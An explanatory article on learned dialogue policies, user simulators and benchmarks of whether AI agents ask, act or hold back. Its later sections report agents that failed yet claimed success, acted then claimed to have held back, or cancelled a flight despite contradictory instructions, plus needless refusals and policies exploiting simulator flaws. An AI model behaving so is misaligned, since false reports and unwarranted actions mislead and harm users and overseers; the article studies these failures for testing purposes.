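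The summary affects only the decision, because the belief update still uses the full belief. If the summary includes the top two probabilities, the policy can respond differently when the leading goal has one strong alternative than when it has many weak ones. But if no feature identifies the uncertain slot, the policy can't learn to check a destination more carefully than a type of food.

### Learning when to confirm from 311 calls

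A system can learn from real users alone if its summary of the conversation is small enough. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) showed this with NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. NJFun needed an activity, a place and a time of day. It summarised the conversation with seven features, including which of these three items it was trying to get and whether the speech recogniser's confidence was low, medium or high. Only 62 combinations of feature values could occur.

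In 42 of these states, Singh and colleagues let the system choose between two sensible actions. The choice was either between an open and a narrow question or between confirming an answer and moving on. That allows 2^42 policies, or about four trillion. During training, NJFun chose at random while 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to complete assigned tasks. The reward was 1 if the system searched for exactly what the task specified and −1 otherwise.

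Singh and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another and what reward followed. From these counts they calculated the value of each action *a* in each state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The sum is over the possible next states *s*′, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s*′. An algorithm repeats the calculation until the values converge, and the policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. Each call provides evidence about every state it passes through, so 311 calls can provide some evidence about four trillion policies.

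The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and asked narrower questions if that failed. It asked callers to confirm their answers mainly when confidence was low. The confidence level at which it stopped confirming differed between the activity, the place and the time, and depended on how the call had gone so far, so a single hand-set threshold could not have produced the same behavior.

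When 21 other employees made 124 calls, NJFun completed 64% of the tasks, compared with 52% in training (p = 0.059). Callers' ratings did not improve. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on each caller's first two tasks, although this could be due to chance, and rose from 46% to 69% on later tasks. Most of the training calls came from people who had already used NJFun, so the policy probably suited practised callers better than new ones.

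The comparison was also easy, since no designer would choose at random. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for training calls that happened to match one of five standard fixed policies. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67, while the 11 that matched a policy of open questions and constant confirmation averaged 0.27. But they had used the same calls to choose the learned policy, which made it look better than it was. In the live test, the learned policy also averaged 0.27, so NJFun may have learned nothing better than a simple rule a designer could have written.

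### Natural actor-critic

Larger systems needed more practice. One widely used algorithm, natural actor-critic, represents the policy as a probability for each action:

π(*a* | *b*) = e^(θ·φₐ(*b*)) / Σ e^(θ·φ(*b*)), with the sum over all actions

Here φₐ(*b*) is a list of features of the belief *b* that matter for action *a*, and θ is a list of weights to learn. Multiplying features by weights gives each action a score. If "confirm" scores 1 and "accept" scores 0, and there are no other actions, the system confirms 73% of the time. Training works like this:

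1. Start with equal weights, so that the system acts at random.
2. Run a batch of conversations and record the beliefs, actions and rewards.
3. Work out how a small change in each weight would make the actions in better-than-average conversations more likely and those in worse ones less likely.
4. Change the weights slightly in that direction and run another batch.

The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is an estimate of the reward that the algorithm fits to each batch. "Natural" refers to a correction for how much a change in the weights alters the action probabilities. Without this correction, learning can stall where changing the weights hardly affects the reward.

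Learning is slow because the main reward arrives only at the end of a conversation. If a conversation succeeds despite a pointless question, training makes that question more likely too. It takes many conversations to work out which actions helped. Young and colleagues say training usually requires about 100,000 dialogues.

The method can also adjust the probabilities inside the belief update to increase the reward. In Gašić and colleagues' simulations, this raised the average reward from 7.35 to 9.03 at an error rate of 35%. But probabilities chosen this way are no longer estimates of how users behave. A designer who wants to read the resulting belief as a probability, or set a threshold on it, would have to recheck its calibration.

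### How simulators play the user

Recorded calls cannot replace all this practice, because they don't show how callers would have reacted if the system had done something else. A simulator can respond to any action. Simulators of this period mostly exchanged dialogue acts with the system rather than speech, and they became more elaborate over time:

| Simulator | How it chooses a reply |
| --- | --- |
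| Bigram | Uses how often real users gave each reply to the system's last act |
| Levin | Also limits replies to those that fit the question, with some chance of extra information |
| Pietquin | Adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction |
| Agenda-based | Keeps a goal and a changing list of things still to say |

The bigram simulator has no goal, so it can generate a request for London in one turn and for Paris in the next. An agenda prevents this, but designers have to write much of it by hand.

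A second program, the error model, imitates the speech recogniser. If the dialogue system tracks a belief, the error model has to produce a whole N-best list with realistic confidence scores. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues used lists of ten guesses in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. These lists left out the right answer 15% of the time, which matched their real data. Real recognisers often repeat their mistakes, so a policy trained with an error model that draws each mistake independently will learn to rely too heavily on asking again.

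### When a policy learns the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong about how users behave. Young and colleagues warn that policies are extremely good at exploiting a simulator's inconsistencies, so a policy can score very well on the simulator it was trained with and then do badly with the public.

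Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, measured how the choice of simulated user affects the learned policy. They built bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators from 697 recorded calls to four versions of the Communicator travel-booking system, and trained a policy on each simulator for 100,000 dialogues. A policy earned 25 points for each of four slots it filled and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and lost a point for every system action.

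The bigram policy averaged 129.9 points on the simulator it was trained on. The best of the four hand-written systems had averaged 108.2 in the recorded calls, so the learned policy seemed 20% better. But the same policy averaged only 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator.

The bigram policy often confirmed a value implicitly without asking anything else. The bigram simulator nearly always answered, because implicit confirmations in the recorded calls usually came with a question, and the simulator had not learned that users were replying to the question. The Pietquin simulator often gave no response when the value was right, so the policy repeatedly wasted turns waiting for one.

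Policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators still did well on the bigram simulator, where the three policies' scores didn't differ significantly. A policy trained on a good simulator can therefore work on a poor one, and testing on a poor simulator does little to show which policy is better.

Testing on a second simulator still misses any mistake that both simulators share. All three learned policies opened by asking for the origin, destination, date and time at once, while the hand-written systems requested only 24% to 43% of the missing slots at a time. Real callers would probably have left out some of the details, confused the recogniser or hung up, but none of the simulators penalised long questions. Only testing with people, or with a simulator that has a limit on how much it can answer, would have exposed the problem.

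Paek calls training and testing on the same simulator "essentially cheating." Paek also considers it unfair to compare a learned policy with a hand-written one using a reward that only the learned policy was optimized for, as researchers often do. If the hand-written policy uses a confidence threshold, researchers should tune it for that reward before the comparison.

### Training directly with people

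A more efficient algorithm can avoid the simulator altogether. Gaussian-process SARSA, or GP-SARSA, estimates the value *Q*(*b*, *a*) of taking action *a* when the belief is *b*. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, because the algorithm compares each estimate with what happened next:

*Q*(*b*, *a*) ≈ *r* + γ*Q*(*b*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *b*′ and *a*′ are the next belief and action, and γ is the discount factor.

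The Gaussian process adds two things. The first is a kernel, a function that determines how similar two beliefs are. If confirming worked well when the top goal had a probability of 0.60, the algorithm also raises its estimate for confirming at 0.62, without trying it there. The designer has to choose a suitable kernel. In the voicemail task, the algorithm learned nearly the best possible policy within 400 dialogues with one kernel, but learned much more slowly with others.

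The algorithm also estimates how uncertain each value is, which makes experimenting on people less risky. Suppose it estimates the value of asking at 12, give or take 1, and the value of accepting at 11, give or take 4. The system draws a random value from each range and takes the action with the higher draw. It will accept about 40% of the time, because accepting might turn out to be better. It will almost never choose an action with a value of −5, give or take 1, whereas an algorithm that experiments by picking actions at random would keep trying that action on callers.

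Gašić and colleagues trained the Cambridge pub guide this way with 252 paid callers, starting from random behaviour. After 680 calls, callers reported about as much success as with a policy trained on the simulator. The simulator had taken several person-years to develop, which probably explains why its policy worked well with people. GP-SARSA could save that work.

### Rewards for tasks the system didn't finish

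The experiment continued to 2,960 calls, but the results did not keep improving. Reported success rose and fell, and after about 1,500 calls it no longer matched how often the system had given callers everything the task required.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Task fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
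| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Reported success when the task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success when it was not | 26% | 57% | 68% |

While the policy was learning from callers, about a third of the rewards for success went to unfinished tasks. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice failure when a system behaves absurdly, but tend to report success when it behaves sensibly. Some also forgot what the task required. Task completion is an imperfect measure too, because it assumes that callers asked for everything they were told to ask for.

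User ratings become less informative as the system improves. Completing a task raised the chance of a good rating by 54 percentage points with the random policy, but by only 26 with the simulator-trained policy. If that 26-point difference held, a policy change that led to ten more completed tasks in every 100 would produce fewer than three more good ratings, and the algorithm could easily miss the improvement.

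In simulation, wrong rewards in 30% of dialogues did more harm than recognition errors at rates that varied randomly up to 50%. A belief tracker can compare what a user says over several turns, but the system gets only one rating per call and has nothing to check it against.

Paid callers give unreliable answers because they have little reason to care whether the pub allows children, but ordinary users' answers are unreliable too. Young and colleagues note that when a system asks users whether they got everything they wanted, many say "yes" out of politeness, while others say "no" because they expected something the system was not designed to do.

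For their next experiment, with a guide to about 150 Cambridge restaurants, Gašić and colleagues let the policy learn from a call only if the caller's rating agreed with a check against the task. This kept 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and learning was smooth. They then compared policies in about 400 new calls each:

| Training | Success | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,000 calls with people | 96.8% | 13.4 |
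| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 91.2% | 11.6 |

The policy that learned from people did significantly better. The figures were lower after more simulated training, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to the simulator, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

A public service cannot use the same filter, because it doesn't know what its callers were supposed to ask for. It could look at what they do next, such as booking a table at the restaurant or calling again with the same request. This evidence is also imperfect, but politeness affects it less.

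### Why companies kept hand-written rules

Companies that had to maintain these systems still had objections after the algorithms improved. Paek, then at Microsoft Research, imagines a client who complains that the system did something puzzling after a long exchange. If the program is hand-written, the developer can find the condition responsible and change it, but with a learned policy the developer may have to alter the reward, the states or the transition probabilities, and any of these changes could affect other decisions.

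Adding a new piece of information to the state means relearning the whole policy. Developers also have to choose that information themselves, because there is no agreed set of variables that works across services. Paek compares their reluctance to use learned policies to the preference for hand-written speech grammars over statistical language models. Developers knew the benefits of the statistical models, but they could predict what a change to a grammar would do. Paek's later paper with Roberto Pieraccini, *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, describes what researchers need to know about commercial systems in order to influence them.

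Some systems combined the two approaches. A hand-written program lists the actions allowed at each point, such as asking for a password before a transfer, and the algorithm chooses among them. Young and colleagues report that this also speeds up learning, because the system doesn't use up calls trying actions like greeting people halfway through a conversation. However, the rules may exclude the best action. Later systems with neural networks kept this arrangement. For example, in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) set the probability of unsuitable actions to zero.

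A company could also keep its entire hand-written policy and use reinforcement learning only to tune the belief update. With GP-SARSA, retraining after a change might take 1,000 calls rather than 100,000. None of this helps the company explain to a client why the system took a particular action, and someone still has to choose the reward. In 2013, Young and colleagues thought commercial use was probably still some way off.

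### Training language models to ask

Language models have a related problem with rewards because developers commonly train them on comparisons of single replies, made by people or other models. If a user writes "optimize the code", a finished program can look more helpful than a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking appears only later in the conversation.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by the conversations that might follow it. The method runs several simulations of the next few turns, with a second language model playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of these conversations, which depends on the quality of the final result, the amount of text and another model's judgement of how well the assistant engaged the user. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent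 by 10.4%. These results are better evidence than a high score with the simulated user, though the earlier problem with ratings is a reason to give more weight to the time saved than to satisfaction.

The reward still depends on how the simulated user behaves. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that "optimize" means "make it faster", and its developer uses the old reward of 20 for success minus one per turn. If a wrong program ends the conversation, writing the faster program immediately earns 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 on average. Asking first takes two turns and earns 18 if the user always answers. But if half of real users leave when they see a question, and that also counts as two turns, asking earns only 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 on average. In that case, training with a simulated user who always answers would teach the assistant to ask, even though writing the program immediately would earn more with real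 users.

The simulated user can also be too strict, as the one in Deng and colleagues' work may have been. A real user might answer "Could you tell me more?" at length, so a model trained to avoid vague questions may not ask one that would have worked.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants do so even less well. Assistants write complete, orderly messages, while people often put little effort into a first request and add details as they go. Naous and colleagues trained models to write the way users do. When one of these models simulated the user in programming and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

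The 17-point drop and the bigram policy's score both show how much a result can depend on the simulator. Developers can reduce this dependence by training with several kinds of simulated user, including some who ignore questions, answer only part of them or change their minds. They should base the frequency of each behaviour on records of real conversations and reserve at least one simulator for testing.

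## Testing the system on real users

A policy that does well with one simulator can do badly with another, and real users may behave like neither. Young and colleagues describe testing dialogue systems with simulated users, recruited people and the public. A bus-information system from Cambridge went through all three kinds of test in 2010. It completed nearly every task with a simulated user and few recognition errors, 89% with recruited callers, and probably 65% with the public. The last figure depends on working out which anonymous competition entry came from Cambridge.

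### Simulated users

A simulator can produce thousands of conversations with little effort, and the tester can set the error rate. Young and colleagues reproduce a comparison that Thomson and Young published in 2010, which used 5,000 simulated dialogues for each system at each error rate. The simulated users wanted hotels, restaurants, bars and other amenities in an invented town. A dialogue succeeded if the system offered a suitable venue and gave all the other details the user wanted. The score was the usual reward of 20 points for success, minus one point per turn.

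One of the three systems was a conventional hand-built manager that used only the top guess about what the user had said. The other two tracked a belief with the Bayesian network described earlier, but one chose its actions by hand-written rules and the other by a trained policy. The error rate, the chance that an item of meaning passed to the manager was wrong, ranged from 0 to 50%.

At low error rates, all three systems scored about the same. As errors increased, the hand-built manager fell behind both belief trackers, and the tracker with the trained policy did better than the one with hand-written rules. The hand-built manager's larger decline supports belief tracking, although that manager also had less information because it ignored the lower-ranked guesses. The trained policy's advantage is weaker evidence if the policy was trained on the simulator used for the test, as was usual.

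The large number of dialogues makes these results precise. If a system succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 dialogues and 4.6 points with 75. But precise results can still be wrong for real users if they behave differently from simulated ones. The simulation also gave all three systems the same error rate, whereas with real callers the error rate depends partly on how the system asks its questions.

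### Recruited callers and the public

People recruited to test a system speak and react as humans do, but they pursue goals that someone else has given them. Young and colleagues say that this creates biases, and that laboratories struggled to recruit enough people for reliable comparisons. Paying people to take part over the internet brought in enough of them, but made it harder to know whether they were attentive.

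The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010 tested the same systems on recruited callers and then on the public. It used Pittsburgh's bus-information line, which Carnegie Mellon's Let's Go system had answered outside office hours since March 2005. Research teams received the Let's Go software and records of past calls, and four systems entered, including Let's Go. Black and colleagues call them SYS1 to SYS4 and don't say who built which system.

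The recruited callers were mostly speech researchers from around the world. A website gave them eight journeys to ask about, using pictures where possible to avoid suggesting what to say. Each caller spoke to each system twice. SYS2, which one graduate student had built as a class project, had connection problems and completed few tasks, so the organisers left it out of the public test. The other three took turns answering public calls in July and August, two days at a time, for 14 days each.

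In this table, the first figure in each pair is for recruited callers and the second is for the public. The public figures for calls and completed tasks leave out calls in which the caller said nothing.

| | SYS1 | SYS3 | SYS4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmations | Extensive | Fewest | Often implicit |
| Calls | 91 / 633 | 75 / 430 | 83 / 670 |
| Tasks completed | 64.9% / 60.3% | 89.4% / 64.6% | 74.6% / 71.9% |
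| Word error rate | 38.4% / 43.8% | 27.9% / 42.5% | 27.5% / 35.7% |
| Seconds per call | 155 / 111 | 96 / 80 | 154 / 126 |
| Turns per call | 18.3 / 16.2 | 10.3 / 9.6 | 14.7 / 11.0 |

SYS3 was clearly the best system with recruited callers, but SYS4 was the best with the public. SYS3's fall of almost 25 points was too large to be due to chance, unlike the small declines for SYS1 and SYS4. SYS3's lead over SYS1 shrank from 24.5 points to 4.3, which is small enough to be due to chance.

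Black and colleagues attribute much of the change to speech recognition. SYS3 and SYS4 had nearly the same word error rate with the researchers, but with the public the rate rose by about 15 points for SYS3 and 8 for SYS4. SYS4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably led callers to give answers it could recognise. The researchers may have needed less guidance. They also stayed on the line longer and used more words per turn, perhaps because they were more patient than people waiting for a bus.

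SYS3 was almost certainly the Cambridge system, although Black and colleagues never identify the entry. Thomson and colleagues report that the Cambridge system succeeded in 67 of 75 calls (89.3%) in the recruited test, 24.5 points better than Let's Go. Both the number of calls and the success rate match SYS3's.

Callers to the Cambridge system could give any information at any time, and the recogniser used the same language model throughout the call. Thomson and colleagues warned that the recogniser could therefore return words that made no sense as an answer to the last question. If the recogniser's N-best list left out what the caller had said, the belief tracker could not recover it on that turn.

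They attributed their 24.5-point gain partly to better speech recognition and partly to better error handling. If their system was SYS3, it lost most of its speech recognition advantage with the public. Its word error rate was 10.5 points lower than SYS1's with recruited callers, but only 1.3 points lower with the public.

### Whether belief tracking coped better with errors

Young and colleagues identify SYS3 and SYS4 as POMDP systems and SYS1 as hand-built. They conclude from the public calls that the POMDP systems were more robust with many recognition errors, while SYS1 was slightly better with few. Black and colleagues describe the relation between word error rate and success as very similar for all the systems. Both papers use the same graph, and three of the review's four authors also worked on the challenge paper.

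These descriptions are compatible, because the POMDP systems can be somewhat higher at the noisy end even though all three curves slope downwards. But neither paper reports a test of whether the difference between the curves could be due to chance. Elsewhere in their review, Young and colleagues say that the POMDP systems "consistently outperformed" the baseline, which is a stronger claim than their description of the graph.

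The graph also compares calls with the same word error rate, so it leaves out how a system's questions affect that rate. Suppose that at an error rate of 40%, one system succeeds in 70% of calls and another in 65%. If the second system's questions reduce its error rate to 30%, where it succeeds in 75% of calls, it will succeed more often than the first system does at 40%. The graph would still show the first system ahead if it kept its five-point lead at every error rate.

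The public test gives limited support to belief tracking. SYS4 did 11.6 points better than the hand-built system, but it also did 7.3 points better than SYS3, which tracked beliefs too. How a system asked for information seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it tracked beliefs.

### When the right answer is "no such bus"

Black and colleagues had to use some judgement in counting successful calls. They counted a call as successful if the system gave a timetable for the journey the caller had asked about, or correctly reported that there was no such bus. They also accepted stops within 15 minutes' walk, times within an hour of the one requested, and a different bus that served the route. They counted any call that ended without information as a failure, although some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived.

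Their figures make it possible to work out how the public calls ended:

| Outcome | SYS1 | SYS3 | SYS4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right timetable | 47.8% | 52.5% | 65.3% |
| Wrong timetable | 7.3% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Correctly said there was no bus | 12.5% | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Wrongly said there was no bus | 13.9% | 17.9% | 11.0% |
| No information | 18.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% |

When the systems told the public there was no bus, they were wrong 53% to 63% of the time, or in about 239 of 414 answers. With recruited callers, SYS3 gave this answer in 11 calls and was right every time. Wrong "no bus" answers were the largest part of SYS3's decline with the public, ahead of the increase in calls that ended without information.

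A bus information system that mishears a stop can easily say there is no bus when there is one, because many pairs of stops have no bus between them. The caller may not notice the mistake, since the answer sounds like a fact about the timetable. A tester who checks the answer only against the system's interpretation will miss it too, so testers need to start from a recording of what the caller said.

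A correct denial can also be unhelpful. Black and colleagues imagine a caller who asks for a bus to the airport. "No" may be strictly true, but it would be more useful to add that the 28X goes there from a stop two blocks away. They ask whether success should be a matter of degree and, if so, how to define it. The definition matters when training a policy to maximise success, because if a bare "no" receives the full reward, training does not favour offering the alternative.

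Tests of language-model agents have a similar problem. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web-browser tasks. A second language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who made each request in their own words. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a job offer, but the simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price first. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the simulated user rated it five out of five, but the automatic checker recorded a failure.

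On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44.1% when the simulated users made the requests. In 11.2% of the cases where a user's request scored lower than the original instructions, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to.

The simulated users' own judgements were an unreliable alternative. In 56% of the failed cases that involved an action, such as booking or sending something, they believed the agent had finished the task. This fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. In some of these cases the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, but in others it had failed and reported success. A tester therefore needs to record what the user asked for, what the agent said it did and what it actually did.

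### Whether agents ask when they should

A system can also reach the correct result by a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that combined a user's first-person camera view with a web browser, and some tasks used requests that could refer to more than one item. A Gemini model chose the right item in 21 of the reviewed runs, but in 18 of these, at least two items still fitted the request when it chose. The final results alone would have made it look as if the model had understood the user.

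Measuring questions directly is better, but a test containing only unclear requests would give full marks to an agent that always asks. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines two errors, under-clarifying (answering when the assistant should ask) and over-clarifying (asking when it should answer). *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, gives evidence that both errors matter. It finds that methods that ask about unclear requests at similar rates can differ considerably in how well they tell unclear requests from clear ones.

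An earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, focused on agents that ask too few questions. To build it, *Learning to Ask* (2024) studied real users' instructions and assembled a set of flawed requests for agents that use software tools. The agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. An automated evaluator stood in for the user to reduce human work.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents act when they should and hold back when they shouldn't. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version differs in one respect, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. One that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that ignores the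 difference and decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini was right in 90.5% of the cases where it should act but only 65.4% of those where it should stop. Opus was right in 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. A developer choosing between them would need to know whether a wrong action or a needless refusal does more harm.

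Only some of these pairs concern what the user meant. On pairs where the second version made the requested action ambiguous, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each got 33% right, and Opus 4.7 got 50%. The test also scores a useful question the same as a refusal, so it can't show whether the agent would have gone on to finish the job.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six unclear ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The models asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth. A developer who changes only the harness may therefore need to test again how often the model asks questions.

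The tests measure the two errors differently, so the figures below show the kinds of mistake agents make but don't rank the models.

| Test and models | Too little asking | Too much asking | What follows a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wrong choice in 5.2% of cases with a vague user | Wrong choice in 63.2% of cases with a precise user | A reply written in advance |
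| Liu and colleagues: average of 17 models | Failed 40.9% of cases where it should stop | Failed 19.4% of cases where it should act, for any reason | The run ends |
| Huang and colleagues: range across harnesses | No question in 73% to 92% of unclear runs | Not the focus of the test | No reply |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra | No question in 77% of information tasks and 47% of action tasks | 76% of questions from all nine models missed what the user had left out | A language model replies |

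Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally answer too soon, but their results are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised that a vague reply called for another question, yet they often kept asking after a precise one. Qwen-2.5-7B had the opposite problem, choosing correctly 96.6% of the time with precise users and 36.5% with vague ones. Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy declines as conversations get longer, but Sonnet and Gemini were more accurate on the third turn than on the second. The third turn included only users who had given unhelpful replies, so the turns are not equally difficult.

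The 40.9% figure from *AgentAbstain* also combines different mistakes. In almost half of these failures, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6% of all cases where it should have stopped, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. Some models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Testers should therefore check the order of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

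Among the newest models in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions most often. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information tasks and 53.5% of action tasks, and Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and 49.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked no questions in the information tasks. A run without a question isn't necessarily a mistake, since the user may have left out nothing important. Of all the questions, 53% were about something the user had already said, but some of these may have been sensible confirmations before an action.

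On the allocation and scheduling problems described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's main error was to hold back needlessly, but the instructions for those problems listed asking as an option. In the browser tasks, it had to recognise for itself that something was missing.

An assistant can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to unclear questions by whether the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption or shows no awareness that the question is unclear. This distinction is useful because a user can correct a stated assumption. A language model sorted 192 sample responses in nearly the same way as the researchers, so testers could use a model to label large numbers of conversations.

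An agent's accuracy on a balanced test can exaggerate how useful its questions will be in practice. Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question for 90% of unclear requests and 10% of clear ones. In a test where half of the requests are unclear, 90% of its questions are justified. If only one request in 20 is unclear in the real service, just 32% are justified. Paired tests are good for measuring the two error rates, but the developer also needs to know how often real requests are unclear.

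### Who answers the agent's questions

Whether a question helps depends on the reply, and the tests handle replies in very different ways. In *AM-Bench*, nobody answers the system's questions, so Huang and colleagues estimate the value of asking. They replace the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing.

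The estimate for missing goals is probably too high. It assumes that the user supplies everything and that the agent works as well as if it had known everything from the start. Laban and colleagues found that models often do worse when the same information arrives over several turns.

When constraints were missing, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but never satisfied all the requirements, partly because nobody had told them about some of the restrictions. In one scheduling task, for example, the reduced version left out the complete version's ban on accessing certain material. Agents should recognise some such limits without being told, but an agent that asked about every possible restriction would be very annoying to use.

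In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user answers the agent's questions but often makes things up. It is a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, given the original instruction and a description of the person it is playing. Li and colleagues found that 78% of its answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, when the agent asked which year the user meant, the simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. An agent that received the original request passed because it didn't ask.

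When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the users' requests changed from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with complete instructions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. In the five cases that changed from success to failure, the simulated user had added a new constraint and the agent had followed it. Forced questions may well be a bad idea, but this experiment can't separate the harm of asking from the harm of unreliable answers.

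Real users can also give wrong answers, though probably not the same ones as simulated users. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhou and others that replaced the simulated customers in an agent test with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more of the necessary information at the start. An agent tested only with simulated customers like these would get little practice with people who leave things out.

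### A minimal test plan

A small team could test an assistant for a single service in five steps:

1. **Define the outcomes.** Count full answers, useful alternatives, correct refusals, wrong refusals and abandoned conversations separately. For every "not available", have a person work out the request from the user's own words and search for it again.
2. **Write sets of related requests.** Take 100 real requests and make three versions of each: one complete, one missing a detail that changes the right action, and one missing a detail that doesn't matter. Record whether the assistant asks, states an assumption or guesses silently, and whether any question concerns the missing detail. Run each version several times.
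3. **Restrict the simulated user.** Give it a list of facts and have it say "I don't know" or "I don't mind" about anything else. Add a second simulated user who sometimes ignores questions. Check a sample of the replies against the list, and use these tests to find faults and compare versions cheaply.
4. **Recruit about 20 people from outside the team.** Let them bring tasks of their own, and ask them to describe what they want to a researcher before they start. This group is too small to measure a success rate precisely, but it can reveal requests and reactions that the simulated users never produce.
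5. **Run a limited public trial.** Alternate between the old and new versions every two days, as in Pittsburgh, and have people check a random sample of conversations from each. About 300 conversations per version give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250.

The public trial should start with actions that are easy to undo. If it includes payments or deletions, the assistant should ask for approval before each one, and the team should check all of those conversations instead of a sample.

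## Limiting the damage when a request is misread

Better belief tracking and better questions make wrong actions rarer but don't eliminate them, and the harm from a wrong action depends on what the system can do. When the Pittsburgh bus information line gave a caller the wrong timetable, the caller could ring back. An agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account can send, delete or buy something before the user notices the mistake.

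### The errors that speech systems tolerated

Commercial speech systems regularly acted on wrong answers. Williams (2010), in *Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs*, gives figures for two telephone services that rejected answers with low confidence scores. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that passed this check. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other rows if every figure is a share of all answers.

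| | Yes/no question | City and state | "How may I help you?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser was wrong | 7.9% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| System accepted the answer | 89.6% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| False acceptances | 1.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| System rejected a right answer | 4.3% | 22.2% | 12.7% |

Keeping false acceptances this low took a lot of callers' time. The system rejected about 40% of the answers that named a city and state, and more than half of the rejected answers were right. Even so, about one answer in 20 was wrong but accepted. Designers could tolerate that because most mistakes added only a few turns to the call.

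These rates describe misheard speech, so they don't predict how often an agent will misread a typed request. But similar rates would be much too high for an agent that acts on its own. If each step had a 1.8% chance of a wrong action and errors were independent, a 20-step task would have a 30% chance of including at least one.

### Rules outside the policy

In a version of the earlier voicemail task, Williams gives the more harmful mistake a larger penalty. The system earns 5 points for the right action and loses 1 for each question it asks. It loses 10 for saving a message the caller wanted to delete, and 20 for deleting one the caller wanted to keep. When the caller says "save", the recogniser returns "save" 70% of the time, "delete" 10% of the time and nothing useful otherwise.

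Suppose that "delete" works the same way, that both wishes are equally likely, and that errors are independent. The best policy then saves a message after hearing "save" once, but deletes one only after hearing "delete" two more times than "save". Callers still wanted to keep 2% of the messages it deletes. A larger penalty for wrong deletions would lower that figure but not to zero, because there is also a penalty for asking another question, and at some point it outweighs the remaining risk.

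Even a low error rate is too high for some actions. Williams argues that dialogue systems must provide guarantees, such as allowing a transfer of funds only after the caller has entered a password. A hand-written program lists the actions the policy may take and leaves out the transfer until the password is correct, so the policy can't transfer money early, however badly training goes.

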